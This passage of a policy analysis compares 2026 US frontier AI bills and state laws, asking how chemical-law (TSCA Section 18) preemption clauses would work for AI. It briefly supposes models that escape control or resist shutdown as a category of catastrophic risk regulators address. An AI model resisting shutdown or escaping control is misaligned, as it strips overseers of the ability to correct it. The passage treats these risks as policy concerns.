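The main addition was a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online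 analysis, describes the bill, even with "a big stick attached", as still mainly a visibility bill.

This section would also benefit the companies by being the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June without the hearings and time limits that the bill would require, so a company that feared a repeat had a reason to support the bill apart from its preemption of state law.

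The preemption clause is much narrower than the June version. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. They could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the clause matches the subjects the federal law would cover and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois acts. AB 2013 would presumably survive, except where its disclosures bear on catastrophic risk. Bullock, who had judged the June draft worse than nothing, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while noting some remaining flaws.

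But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed the law. States would lose authority over the three areas on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks. The largest developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room to take on clients. This delay fixed a problem in the June draft, which could have required companies to hire auditors that did not yet exist. But if the Under Secretary never licensed an auditor, the bill's strongest duty would never take effect, and Illinois would still lose its audit requirement.

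The size thresholds create a related problem. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, and would have to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. If the thresholds rose, some companies would no longer have the federal duties, but the override would still protect them because it covers every developer of an AI model, whatever its size. Under TSCA, by contrast, states can still regulate a use that EPA leaves out of its evaluation.

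California might also argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", since they predate the bill. The summary from Trahan's office shows that the sponsors intended the opposite, but courts do not have to follow it.

The July bill provides much less money. It authorizes no funds for the regulator, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of the registry. An Under Secretary with three rulemakings due in six months would have to rely on whatever money Congress gave the Commerce Department.

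### The Senate talks

In September attention moved to the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were running the talks.

Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes the bill's terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the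 government would have, and they disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Unlike the House bills, a duty of care can bind a company as soon as the law takes effect, without waiting for an agency to write rules, so a slow regulator would do less harm. But nobody knows what the duty requires until a court or an agency decides. Without a published text, it is also impossible to tell who could sue over a breach or which state laws it would preempt.

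On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition warned Congress not to give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

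The talks appear to have stalled. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that the committee might hold one. But on December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills before Congress, none of which came from these negotiations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

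In October, Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

### The three bills of December

By December 4, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues report that none would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

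The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers among the bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to evaluate models. Obernolte sponsored the July version but is not a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but it would require a company to get approval, in effect a license, before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does case by case.

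Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with support from both parties, coming from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The government would write the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

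Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is progressing so quickly. But it would do less harm than the one-year wait in the June draft, because state laws would stay in force in the meantime. California, for example, would keep collecting incident reports while CAISI wrote its standards.

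The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Main federal duties | Regulator and money | Power to stop a release | State law lost | For how long | Does the loss wait for federal action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Safety frameworks, model and incident reports, audits every six months | CAISI; $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus fees | None | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Three years | No |
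| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, with minimum requirements for frameworks and the toughest audits only for the largest companies | New Under Secretary of Commerce; fees for the registry only | Temporary emergency orders | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | No |
| Senate talks (September) | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Not settled | Yes, with a right to go to court | State AI laws, scope not published | Not published | Not published |
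| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, no binding safety standards | New Commerce Department regulator | Yes | No stronger state law | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations and approval before release | New Commerce Department regulator | Yes, through licensing | No stronger state law | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government standards and evaluators, liability, limits on the pace of development | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Yes, with emergency orders available early | No stronger state law | Does not apply | Does not apply |

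### Why the terms changed

The first change came between June and July, before the election, because the June clause had lost the sponsors support that they could regain by narrowing it. Bullock and others had told them how to do so. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, said he had done so to help produce a better bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Peters crediting researchers, experts and advocates for the result.

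Events also pushed lawmakers to offer stronger federal regulation. Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual hacking ability in April, and the Fable 5 episode in June showed that the executive branch would block a model with or without a statute. The September letter cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblower accounts. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to support work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to that statement. The act would direct CAISI to track AI systems that do AI research. The SAFE AI Act addresses the same concern more directly by limiting the pace of development.

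By December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A mandatory audit was one of the main things the June draft offered. It is worth less as a concession if the executive branch already demands one, although a president can drop that demand far more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

The midterm elections probably explain much of why preemption disappeared. When Trahan accepted it in June, Republicans decided which bills moved in the House. The Republican-led talks in September still included it. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January 2027. They could then expect to write the next bill themselves, and had little reason to start by conceding preemption, which most of their allies opposed.

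The shift also partly reflects a change in who wrote the bills. Democrats lead all three December bills, and many Democrats rejected preemption from the start. Nothing in the bills shows that Obernolte or Cruz has given up on preemption. The best evidence of movement among Republicans is the support of one member, Maloy, for the SAFE AI Act.

Preemption could return in negotiations. A Democratic majority would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump, who asked Congress in March to override burdensome state AI laws, could veto a bill. The companies would also get less from the December bills than from the July one, because they would face stronger federal powers and keep their obligations under state law.

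## How would the chemical law's preemption clauses work if written for frontier AI?

None of the three frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would override stronger state laws. If preemption returns to the negotiations, Congress could borrow wording from Section 18 of TSCA. A close copy would leave nearly all of the California, New York and Illinois laws in force, because they mostly require companies to disclose information and Section 18 mostly exempts such requirements. It would mainly block tougher laws that no state has passed yet. The pause on new state rules during a federal review would suit AI least, because AI can change a great deal in the three years a review can take.

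Section 18 overrides state law one chemical at a time, so a version for frontier AI would need something to replace the chemical. An override tied to individual AI models would be out of date almost as soon as it took effect, because developers release new models every few months. It would probably be best to tie the override to a type of risk instead. The state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act already divide catastrophic risk into roughly three types: models that help with weapons, models that commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes on their own, and models that escape control.

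### An override that waits for a federal rule

Under Section 18, a federal rule preempts a state restriction only once the rule takes effect, and only for the hazards and uses it covers. Suppose Congress passes an AI law on these terms on July 1, 2027, and the new regulator's first rule takes effect a year later, covering weapons and cyberattacks but leaving loss of control for later. State limits on the first two risks would then end. Until a federal rule covered loss of control, a state could still require developers to prove that they can shut down a model that resists control.

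This order of events matches past practice. Bullock finds that with railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet, preemption came only after the federal government had decided how to regulate. The July bill would have reversed the order, taking authority from the states on enactment and then giving the regulator 180 days to write the main rules. With Section 18's trigger, state law would still apply to companies if a federal rule was late, so they would have a reason to help the regulator get staff and money.

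In return, companies would lose the immediate relief they want most, and might get relief only piecemeal. Dividing state and federal authority by risk is also difficult. Protecting a model from theft reduces every kind of catastrophic risk, so a court might struggle to decide whether a state security requirement concerns weapons, which the federal rule covers, or loss of control, which it does not. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the regulator to list in each rule the state duties it replaces. Section 18 does not require this.

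Congress would also have to add companies to the scope clause, because Section 18 limits the override by hazard and use but not by who must obey the federal rule. For example, Illinois would require a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor from 2028. The July bill would have overridden that requirement without requiring a yearly audit of this developer, because its audit threshold was $1 billion in AI spending, according to Rep. Trahan's office. If the override covered only the companies that the federal rule covers, Illinois could still require the audit.

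The date of the override also needs to change. An AI clause could preempt state law only from the date when companies must comply with the federal rule, which would avoid the gap in protection that Section 18 can leave. Companies would follow state law a little longer, but this would cost them little if they already meet its requirements.

### Sparing the duty to report

Section 18 lets states require "reporting, monitoring, or other information" about a chemical unless federal law already requires it. Most of SB 53's requirements are of this kind. Under a similar clause for AI, developers would keep publishing safety frameworks and model reports, and sending incident reports to California, until the federal regulator required the same information.

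A few of the duties in the state laws are harder to classify:

| State duty | Treatment under a copy of Section 18 | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and model reports | Spared as an information duty | When federal law requires the same publication |
| Follow the published framework | Unclear, because it governs conduct as well as disclosure | At the latest, when a federal rule covers the same risk |
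| Report serious incidents | Spared as an information duty | When federal law requires the same reports |
| Hire an outside auditor (Illinois) | Treated like a chemical testing requirement, because an audit produces new information | When federal law requires an audit likely to produce the same information |
| File an ownership statement before operating (New York and Illinois) | Unclear, because a company that does not file may not operate | Probably when a federal registry asks for the same facts |
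| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Outside the override | No end date |

A company might argue that fining it for breaking its own framework restricts how it builds models. California could answer that the duty to follow the framework only makes the published information reliable, since people can't learn much from a framework the company is free to ignore. California has the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by listing the duty among the exceptions.

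The July bill did almost the opposite of Section 18. It overrode state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three states have enacted. Judging by the summary from Trahan's office, it did not clearly stop a state from requiring approval before a model's release. A clause copied from Section 18 would leave the existing duties in place but, once a federal rule took effect, would block a state approval requirement for the same risk. AI companies might accept that trade if they worry more about future state licensing than about the existing duties. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent.

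Exempting state information requirements from preemption would also avoid some arguments about what counts as AI development. The White House framework of March 2026 would stop states from regulating development but leave them some power over use. A Just Security article asks where a law would fall if it made developers report their safety tests without requiring any tests. Under Section 18's wording, that law would survive because it requires information. The article also discusses state laws that require bias audits of automated hiring tools. These laws apply a general ban on discrimination, but their text names AI, so a clause that saves only "generally applicable" laws might not protect them. Section 18 lists the kinds of law it spares, such as air and water rules, and an AI version could list civil rights law too.

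Section 18 does not distinguish between information that a company must publish and information that it must give to an agency in confidence, and this weakness would matter more for AI. *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), the text of the July bill, exempts the auditors' assessment reports from Freedom of Information Act requests. If a federal office already received those reports in confidence, a company could argue that federal law "required" the same findings, so a state may no longer make it publish them. The public would then lose access to the findings. An AI clause should therefore preempt a state's publication requirement only when federal law also requires publication.

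States could also copy a federal AI rule and enforce it themselves, as Section 18 allows for chemicals, provided their penalties were no harsher than the federal ones. This could mean higher fines in California, because SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, while the July bill allowed $1 million per violation per day.

### A pause of three years, with dates

An AI pause on the chemical model would start when the regulator published the scope of its review. It would end no later than the review's deadline, three years after selection plus up to six months. Suppose a federal AI regulator selects loss of control for review on July 1, 2027, and takes the full six months to publish the scope:

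| Date | Event | Can a state adopt a new limit on this risk? |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Regulator selects the risk | Yes |
| January 1, 2028 | Regulator publishes the scope | No, from this point |
| July 1, 2030 | Three-year deadline | Yes, unless the regulator extends it |
| January 1, 2031 | Latest deadline | Yes |
| January 1, 2033 | Final rule due, if the evaluation appears on the latest deadline | Yes, until the rule takes effect |

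The pause would last 30 months, or 36 with the extension. A state could then act again for two years or more, until the federal rule preempted its law.

An estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives some idea of how much could change in that time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double 10 times (36 ÷ 3.6) over the 36-month pause, a 1,024-fold increase (2^10).

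The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. Its last column uses the four-month doubling time from METR's earlier work.

| Period | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Growth at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking deadline in the July bill | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times | 3 times |
| Pause without the extension | 30 | 8.3 | 320 times | 180 times |
| Pause with the extension | 36 | 10 | 1,024 times | 512 times |
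| From selection to the latest deadline | 42 | 11.7 | 3,250 times | 1,450 times |

Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If a 36-month pause had begun then and the trend had held, they would be handling tasks of about 27,600 hours by its end, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. Few people would expect such a long extrapolation to be exact, but even if the doubling time lengthened to a year, task length would still grow eightfold during the pause.

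These figures measure task length, and a model that can complete tasks a thousand times longer is not a thousand times more dangerous. The figures also fit some kinds of work better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Still, coding is among the kinds of work where models are improving fastest, and it is closely related to cyberattacks, one of the risks the state laws address.

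The pause would not affect the three existing state laws, because it blocks only new restrictions. The Illinois audit, due to start in 2028, should also survive, because Section 18 protects statutes enacted before the pause even if some of their duties begin later. New York could probably still add reporting requirements by regulation, because the pause does not block information duties. For the same reason, a fourth state could copy SB 53. The pause would stop a state from setting its own safety standard for models or requiring approval before release, even if a serious incident persuaded legislators that one of these was necessary.

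The case for some pause is reasonable. Bullock writes that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to regulate a complex technology, and a state that set a technical standard just before the federal one would waste its own money and the companies'. The July bill gave its regulator 180 days to write three rules, and a pause of that length would be much easier to defend. On METR's estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly triple in that time.

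The chemical law's waiver would give states some relief during a long pause, but it would need new terms. It normally requires peer-reviewed science, while much of the evidence on frontier AI first appears in reports from developers and testing organizations. METR, for example, published its estimate on its own website. A clause that accepted only journal articles would exclude much of the best evidence. EPA also has 110 days to decide on a waiver, which is almost exactly one doubling at METR's rate.

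### Freezing state laws or letting them grow

Section 18 has two grandfather clauses. The 2016 clause protects only the restrictions a state already had, while the 2003 clause also protects new rules made under an old law. For AI, the choice between them would matter a great deal, and so would the wording of the date.

Suppose Congress chose December 5, 2026, as the cutoff. A clause protecting state laws *enacted* by then would save all three frontier laws. One protecting only laws *in effect* by then would save just California's, because the New York and Illinois acts do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

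A clause based on the 2016 law would also freeze the three laws at their present wording. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model, the laws would not cover those models, and the states could not lower the threshold.

A clause on the 2003 model would let states make new rules under the powers their existing laws give them. But Bullock points out that, of the three state laws, only New York's explicitly gives an agency power to write regulations. California reviews its definitions every year, but changing them would probably take a new statute, which would not clearly count as action under the old one. So a clause that seems to protect three states might let only New York add rules. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock also doubts that a state financial agency could regulate California software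 companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

Congress could settle this by protecting named state laws "as amended". California and Illinois could then update their laws, but companies would face three state legislatures that could keep raising the national standard. The other 47 states would have no such power, however serious the risk became. Their position would be much like that of states that had no chemical program in 2016.

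No published frontier bill appears to include an explicit grandfather clause, though the July bill came close by accident. If California had persuaded a court that SB 53's duties were not "new", the state could have kept them but not strengthened them, since any stronger duties would clearly be new.

### A federal finding that a model is safe

An AI version of EPA's finding of no unreasonable risk would stop a state from banning or limiting a model because of a risk that the regulator had examined and judged acceptable. State reporting duties and lawsuits would still be allowed, as they are under Section 18.

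A finding of this kind would be most valuable to a company whose model had just passed a demanding federal test, because without it any state could reach a different conclusion on the same evidence. A preemption clause of this type would fit naturally with the MONITOR Act's approval before release.

A finding about an AI model is less stable than one about a chemical. A solvent keeps its properties from year to year, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and a user may remove its safeguards. The July bill, which gave the government power to suspend models, dealt with a similar problem. The text from Rep. Trahan's office extends an emergency order to later versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A safety finding, by contrast, should cover only the version that the regulator tested, with the safeguards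 it had at the time, and should lapse after a substantial modification. Companies would then need a new finding each time, which may be costly for a model that changes monthly.

The July bill kept the June draft's test, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. A model could therefore pass while posing a considerable risk to the public. If a passing result blocked state law, a state could not protect its residents from a risk that the auditor had acknowledged and found worth taking.

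A private auditor's opinion should not count as the finding either. Developers would choose and pay the auditors, and the July bill kept the June draft's protection for auditors against lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence," and an auditor that had followed the federal rules could not be guilty of it. A developer could in effect buy an exemption from state law, and the victims of a disaster could rarely sue the auditor that provided it.

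Section 18 at least requires a formal decision. EPA's failure to act on a chemical never counts as a finding that it is safe. The Senate terms that Stan reported in September did not make the override of state AI laws depend on a review, so a state might have lost its authority over a model that no federal official had looked at. Anthropic's draft bill went further. According to Hashim, its wording would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

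### Replacing state duties one for one

Two remedies for the chemical law's failures have supporters in the AI debate. One is to override a state duty only when federal law replaces it with an equivalent one. Bullock proposed this in late 2025, using SB 53 as an example. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies, it could override section 4 of SB 53, which does the same. If it required frontier developers to publish their safety practices, it could override section 2. The July bill took a similar approach, subject by subject.

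Companies would not get the broad relief that some of them want, because state laws on subjects Congress had not addressed would stay in force. States could no longer strengthen the duties Congress had taken over, and that loss could matter more each year as models improve.

A federal requirement can cover the same subject as a state one and still be weaker. Anthropic's draft would, like the July bill, have replaced state frontier laws with a federal requirement for outside evaluation. But as Hashim describes, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Illinois has rules to keep its auditors independent. A true one-to-one clause would leave the state duty in place if the federal one were weaker. Someone would have to compare the two, and companies would probably want a federal court to do it.

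Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes a different kind of trade. His proposal would create a federal transparency law somewhat stronger than the state ones and, in return, override state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosure and "mental health". The "mental health" category would cover subjects that the federal law didn't address. Bullock thinks that category is too broad but that the proposal's balance is about right, partly because it names the kinds of state law it would override.

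### Putting an end date on preemption

The other remedy with supporters is a sunset, which ends the override on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Ball proposed three years, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act adopted the same length. Bullock suggested that even three years might be too long, noting that ChatGPT had been released less than three years before he wrote, and that two might suit narrow categories of state law.

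The July bill dropped the sunset on preemption, so states would have had to wait indefinitely for Congress to restore their authority. By contrast, the federal government would have needed a new justification every 90 days to keep a model suspended.

A sunset on preemption would give companies less certainty, because they would have to plan for state laws that could return on a known date. They would also have to ask Congress to renew preemption, and opponents could demand stronger federal rules in exchange.

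States would still be preempted until the sunset. On METR's estimate, the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow about a hundredfold in two years (24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings).

### Ending the override when the regulator fails

The chemical law's pause on state action ended on its legal deadline even though EPA had not finished its work. Congress could write the same rule into an AI law, so that states get their authority back if the regulator misses a deadline. The July bill set 180-day deadlines for its main rules, but missing them would not affect its override of state laws. A clause could let states enforce their laws again from day 181 until the rules take effect.

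Companies would object to bearing the consequences of a delay they did not cause. The clause is partly meant to have this effect, since companies have more influence over the regulator's budget than most people do. A harder problem is that an administration hostile to regulation could issue a weak, hurried rule, so the clause would need to define what a rule must contain to meet the deadline. States would also have to decide quickly whether to enforce laws they might have to set aside again a few months later.

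Tying the override to funding would also address the risk that Congress underfunds the federal regulator. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, but Congress could have provided less without restoring any state authority. A funding trigger could suspend the override in any year when Congress provided less than a set amount. But Congress often funds agencies through short stopgap laws, so state rules might take effect and lapse several times a year. A six-month grace period would help companies but leave states without authority for longer. States would need to keep some enforcement staff for laws that might never come back into force. Members of Congress who disliked preemption could also end it by blocking the regulator's budget, although they would lose the federal protection as well.

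No published AI bill appears to contain either trigger. The nearest argument comes from Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing. Responding to Anthropic's draft, Purser said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". A law could combine such a system, which would address rules that go out of date, with the triggers, which address rules that are never issued.

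### Automatic waivers

If EPA misses its deadline for deciding a state's waiver request during the pause, Section 18 grants the waiver automatically, but it does not do so after final action. An AI law could grant waivers automatically at both stages. A state that wanted stricter protection against models that help build weapons would submit its rule and evidence, and it would receive the waiver if an overworked regulator did not decide in time. Nobody appears to have proposed this for frontier AI.

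A badly drafted state rule could take effect because a federal office was short of staff, though allowing court review of automatic approvals would reduce that risk for companies. States would have to assemble the evidence, which small states could rarely afford to do, and the waiver would still be only temporary if it followed the chemical model. Automatic approval would also protect states less from a regulator that opposed state action than from a neglectful one, because a regulator that opposed it could reject every request on the last day.

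The waiver test would also need careful drafting. Section 18's waiver depends on the burden on interstate commerce. Just Security notes that the White House's "undue burden" test concerns the burden on AI development and use instead, so a state rule that left interstate commerce alone could still be preempted because it slowed the adoption of AI. An AI waiver that used the White House test would protect very few safety rules, since almost all of them slow development somewhat.

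### State law after a federal rule disappears

When the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's methylene chloride rule in September 2026, Section 18 did not specify what would happen to the state restrictions the rule had displaced. An AI law could settle this with one sentence making displaced state laws enforceable again, without a new vote, if a court strikes down the federal rule or the regulator repeals it. The law could also bar punishing anyone for what they did while the federal rule was in force.

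A delay of 60 or 90 days before the state laws returned would give companies time to prepare. They would still have to pay to track dormant laws in several states, and they might end up worse off if they won a court challenge to a federal rule. That risk would usefully deter lawsuits meant only to leave a subject unregulated. For states, the main drawback is not knowing whether to keep staff ready to enforce a law that may never return. The clause should also cover state laws passed while the federal rule stood, because Section 18 leaves their validity in doubt.

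No AI bill appears to include a clause of this kind, but the three state frontier laws contain a similar one. California, for example, must stop accepting a federal incident-reporting rule that no longer meets its conditions. Congress could apply the same principle by ending preemption whenever a federal rule became weaker than it was when it first displaced state law. Companies would then gain less from lobbying to weaken federal rules, and states would have to be ready to prove in court that a rule had become weaker.

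## Does AI differ from chemicals in ways that change the lesson?

Some differences between AI and chemicals strengthen the case for a federal regulator, since a developer sells the same model in every state and some of the worst risks concern national security. But overriding state law before that regulator has done its work is more dangerous for AI, because AI changes faster than chemicals and no federal agency has ever had powers over it like those EPA has had over chemicals since 1976. The lesson from chemicals about timing therefore applies more strongly to AI, though some of the other lessons don't carry over.

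### One model for fifty states

A manufacturer can sell a reformulated paint stripper in one state and its usual product everywhere else. A frontier AI developer would find this much harder. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, it spends heavily on research and data centers before it sells anything, then serves each extra customer at low cost. Training a second model just for California would lose that advantage, so a state's rules on training would in practice govern models used everywhere, including by people in other states who cannot vote out the legislators who wrote the rules.

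This is the best argument for a federal ceiling on AI, and stronger than the supply-chain argument the chemical industry made in 2011. But it applies to rules that require changes to the model, while the three state frontier laws mostly require documents and reports, which cost about the same to prepare whether one state or fifty read them.

Congress has overridden a single state's rule before. In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, although experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk. About half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending, so the rule might well have spread. Less than a month after Vermont's rule took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that one state's unusual rule justifies an override only if the rule is also flawed and likely to become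 the national standard. In 2025 they found that no state AI law met this test. Colorado's came closest, but other states had declined to copy it.

Supporters of early preemption can reply that Congress is less able to respond quickly than it was in 2016. Bullock accepts that polarization may make narrow, one-at-a-time overrides harder to pass. But gridlock would also make it harder to pass the federal safety law that was supposed to follow a broad override.

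Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing titled *AI at a Crossroads* that states were importing European-style regulation. His description fits the bills that failed better than the laws that passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the European Union's AI Act and finds that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. The exception was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters, two measures that European legislators never seriously considered. State politics has so far blocked the heaviest proposals without help from Congress.

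### National security and federal expertise

A state toxicologist can read most of the studies that EPA reads, but judging whether an AI model would help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified information that no state official is allowed to see.

Bullock argues that AI may have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two, and that serious regulation may then be necessary. On this view, only the federal government has the resources for such regulation or can be trusted with the most sensitive work. Bullock says Congress should start building that capacity now because an agency cannot acquire the competence in days or months, and credits the AI policy writer Anton Leicht with making the same point about capacity.

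The Illinois audit is Bullock's main example of what a state cannot do. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write rules that would stop this, whereas the June 2026 federal draft would have let CAISI license auditors and revoke their licenses.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a broad override on these grounds. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to block state laws on building and operating reactors, as well as state laws motivated by concern about radiation. But that override came with a strong federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants and, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial plant.

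Nothing comparable exists for AI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that CAISI has about $15 million in 2026 and no legal authority over anyone. Its British counterpart has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, yet it played only a minor part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The American Enterprise Institute's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* also warns that the government may be unable to evaluate frontier risks as quickly as it needs to.

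The expertise argument concerns what the federal government could do if Congress paid for it. That is a good reason to create a regulator, but a state law requiring a company to publish its safety plan does not stop Congress from creating one. Such a law also does not usually endanger secrets, since CSIS notes that developers may publish redacted versions. Bullock made the expertise argument at length but still judged the June draft harmful overall because it preempted so much.

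Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who testified at the same House hearing, goes further. He reads the Constitution as making the federal government alone responsible for matters that affect the country's economic and political stability, so states may not act on them even when the federal government has not. Courts sometimes strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce when Congress has not legislated, but they first weigh the burden against the law's benefits. The Supremacy Clause gives force to federal laws, and there is no federal law on frontier safety.

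### Few companies, free to move

Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. Supporters of preemption worry that a state could drive these companies away, and that the whole country would lose if one moved abroad.

A developer would gain little by moving to another state. The New York and Illinois laws apply to developers that deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, wherever they are based. A company that left California but kept its customers in the three states would still have most of the same duties. It might escape California's whistleblower protections, because most of the employees they cover live there. Moving to Europe would subject a company to broader rules than any American state has passed.

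The small number of companies has another effect, which helps the case for a federal bargain. EPA has hundreds of chemicals waiting for assessment, while an AI regulator would have a few companies to watch and could put inspectors inside each of them, as the nuclear regulator does. EPA's record may therefore overstate how slow an AI regulator would have to be. These companies release new models every few months, which weakens the comparison, but the industry can still use it as a fair answer to the charge that any federal regulator would take decades.

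### What does a patchwork cost?

The cost of a patchwork is the extra expense of obeying several state laws instead of one. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours spends almost nothing more to meet California's 15-day deadline. The figures that supporters of preemption cite mostly measure the cost of having any rule at all, not this extra expense.

Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output. The projection covers only that law, which Colorado has since replaced with a lighter one. A federal law with the same duties would impose such costs on all fifty states. Crenshaw also counts more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025, but most bills never become law.

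The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Complying with a single national law could cost as much. The group's warnings concern small businesses, while most duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. S&P Global quotes one of its staff conceding that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

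More careful estimates exist for individual rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examines a study that California commissioned from economists on new privacy rules, which require companies to assess cybersecurity risks and let consumers opt out of automated decisions. That work could show whether a rule is worth its cost, but not how much companies would save if every state had the same rule.

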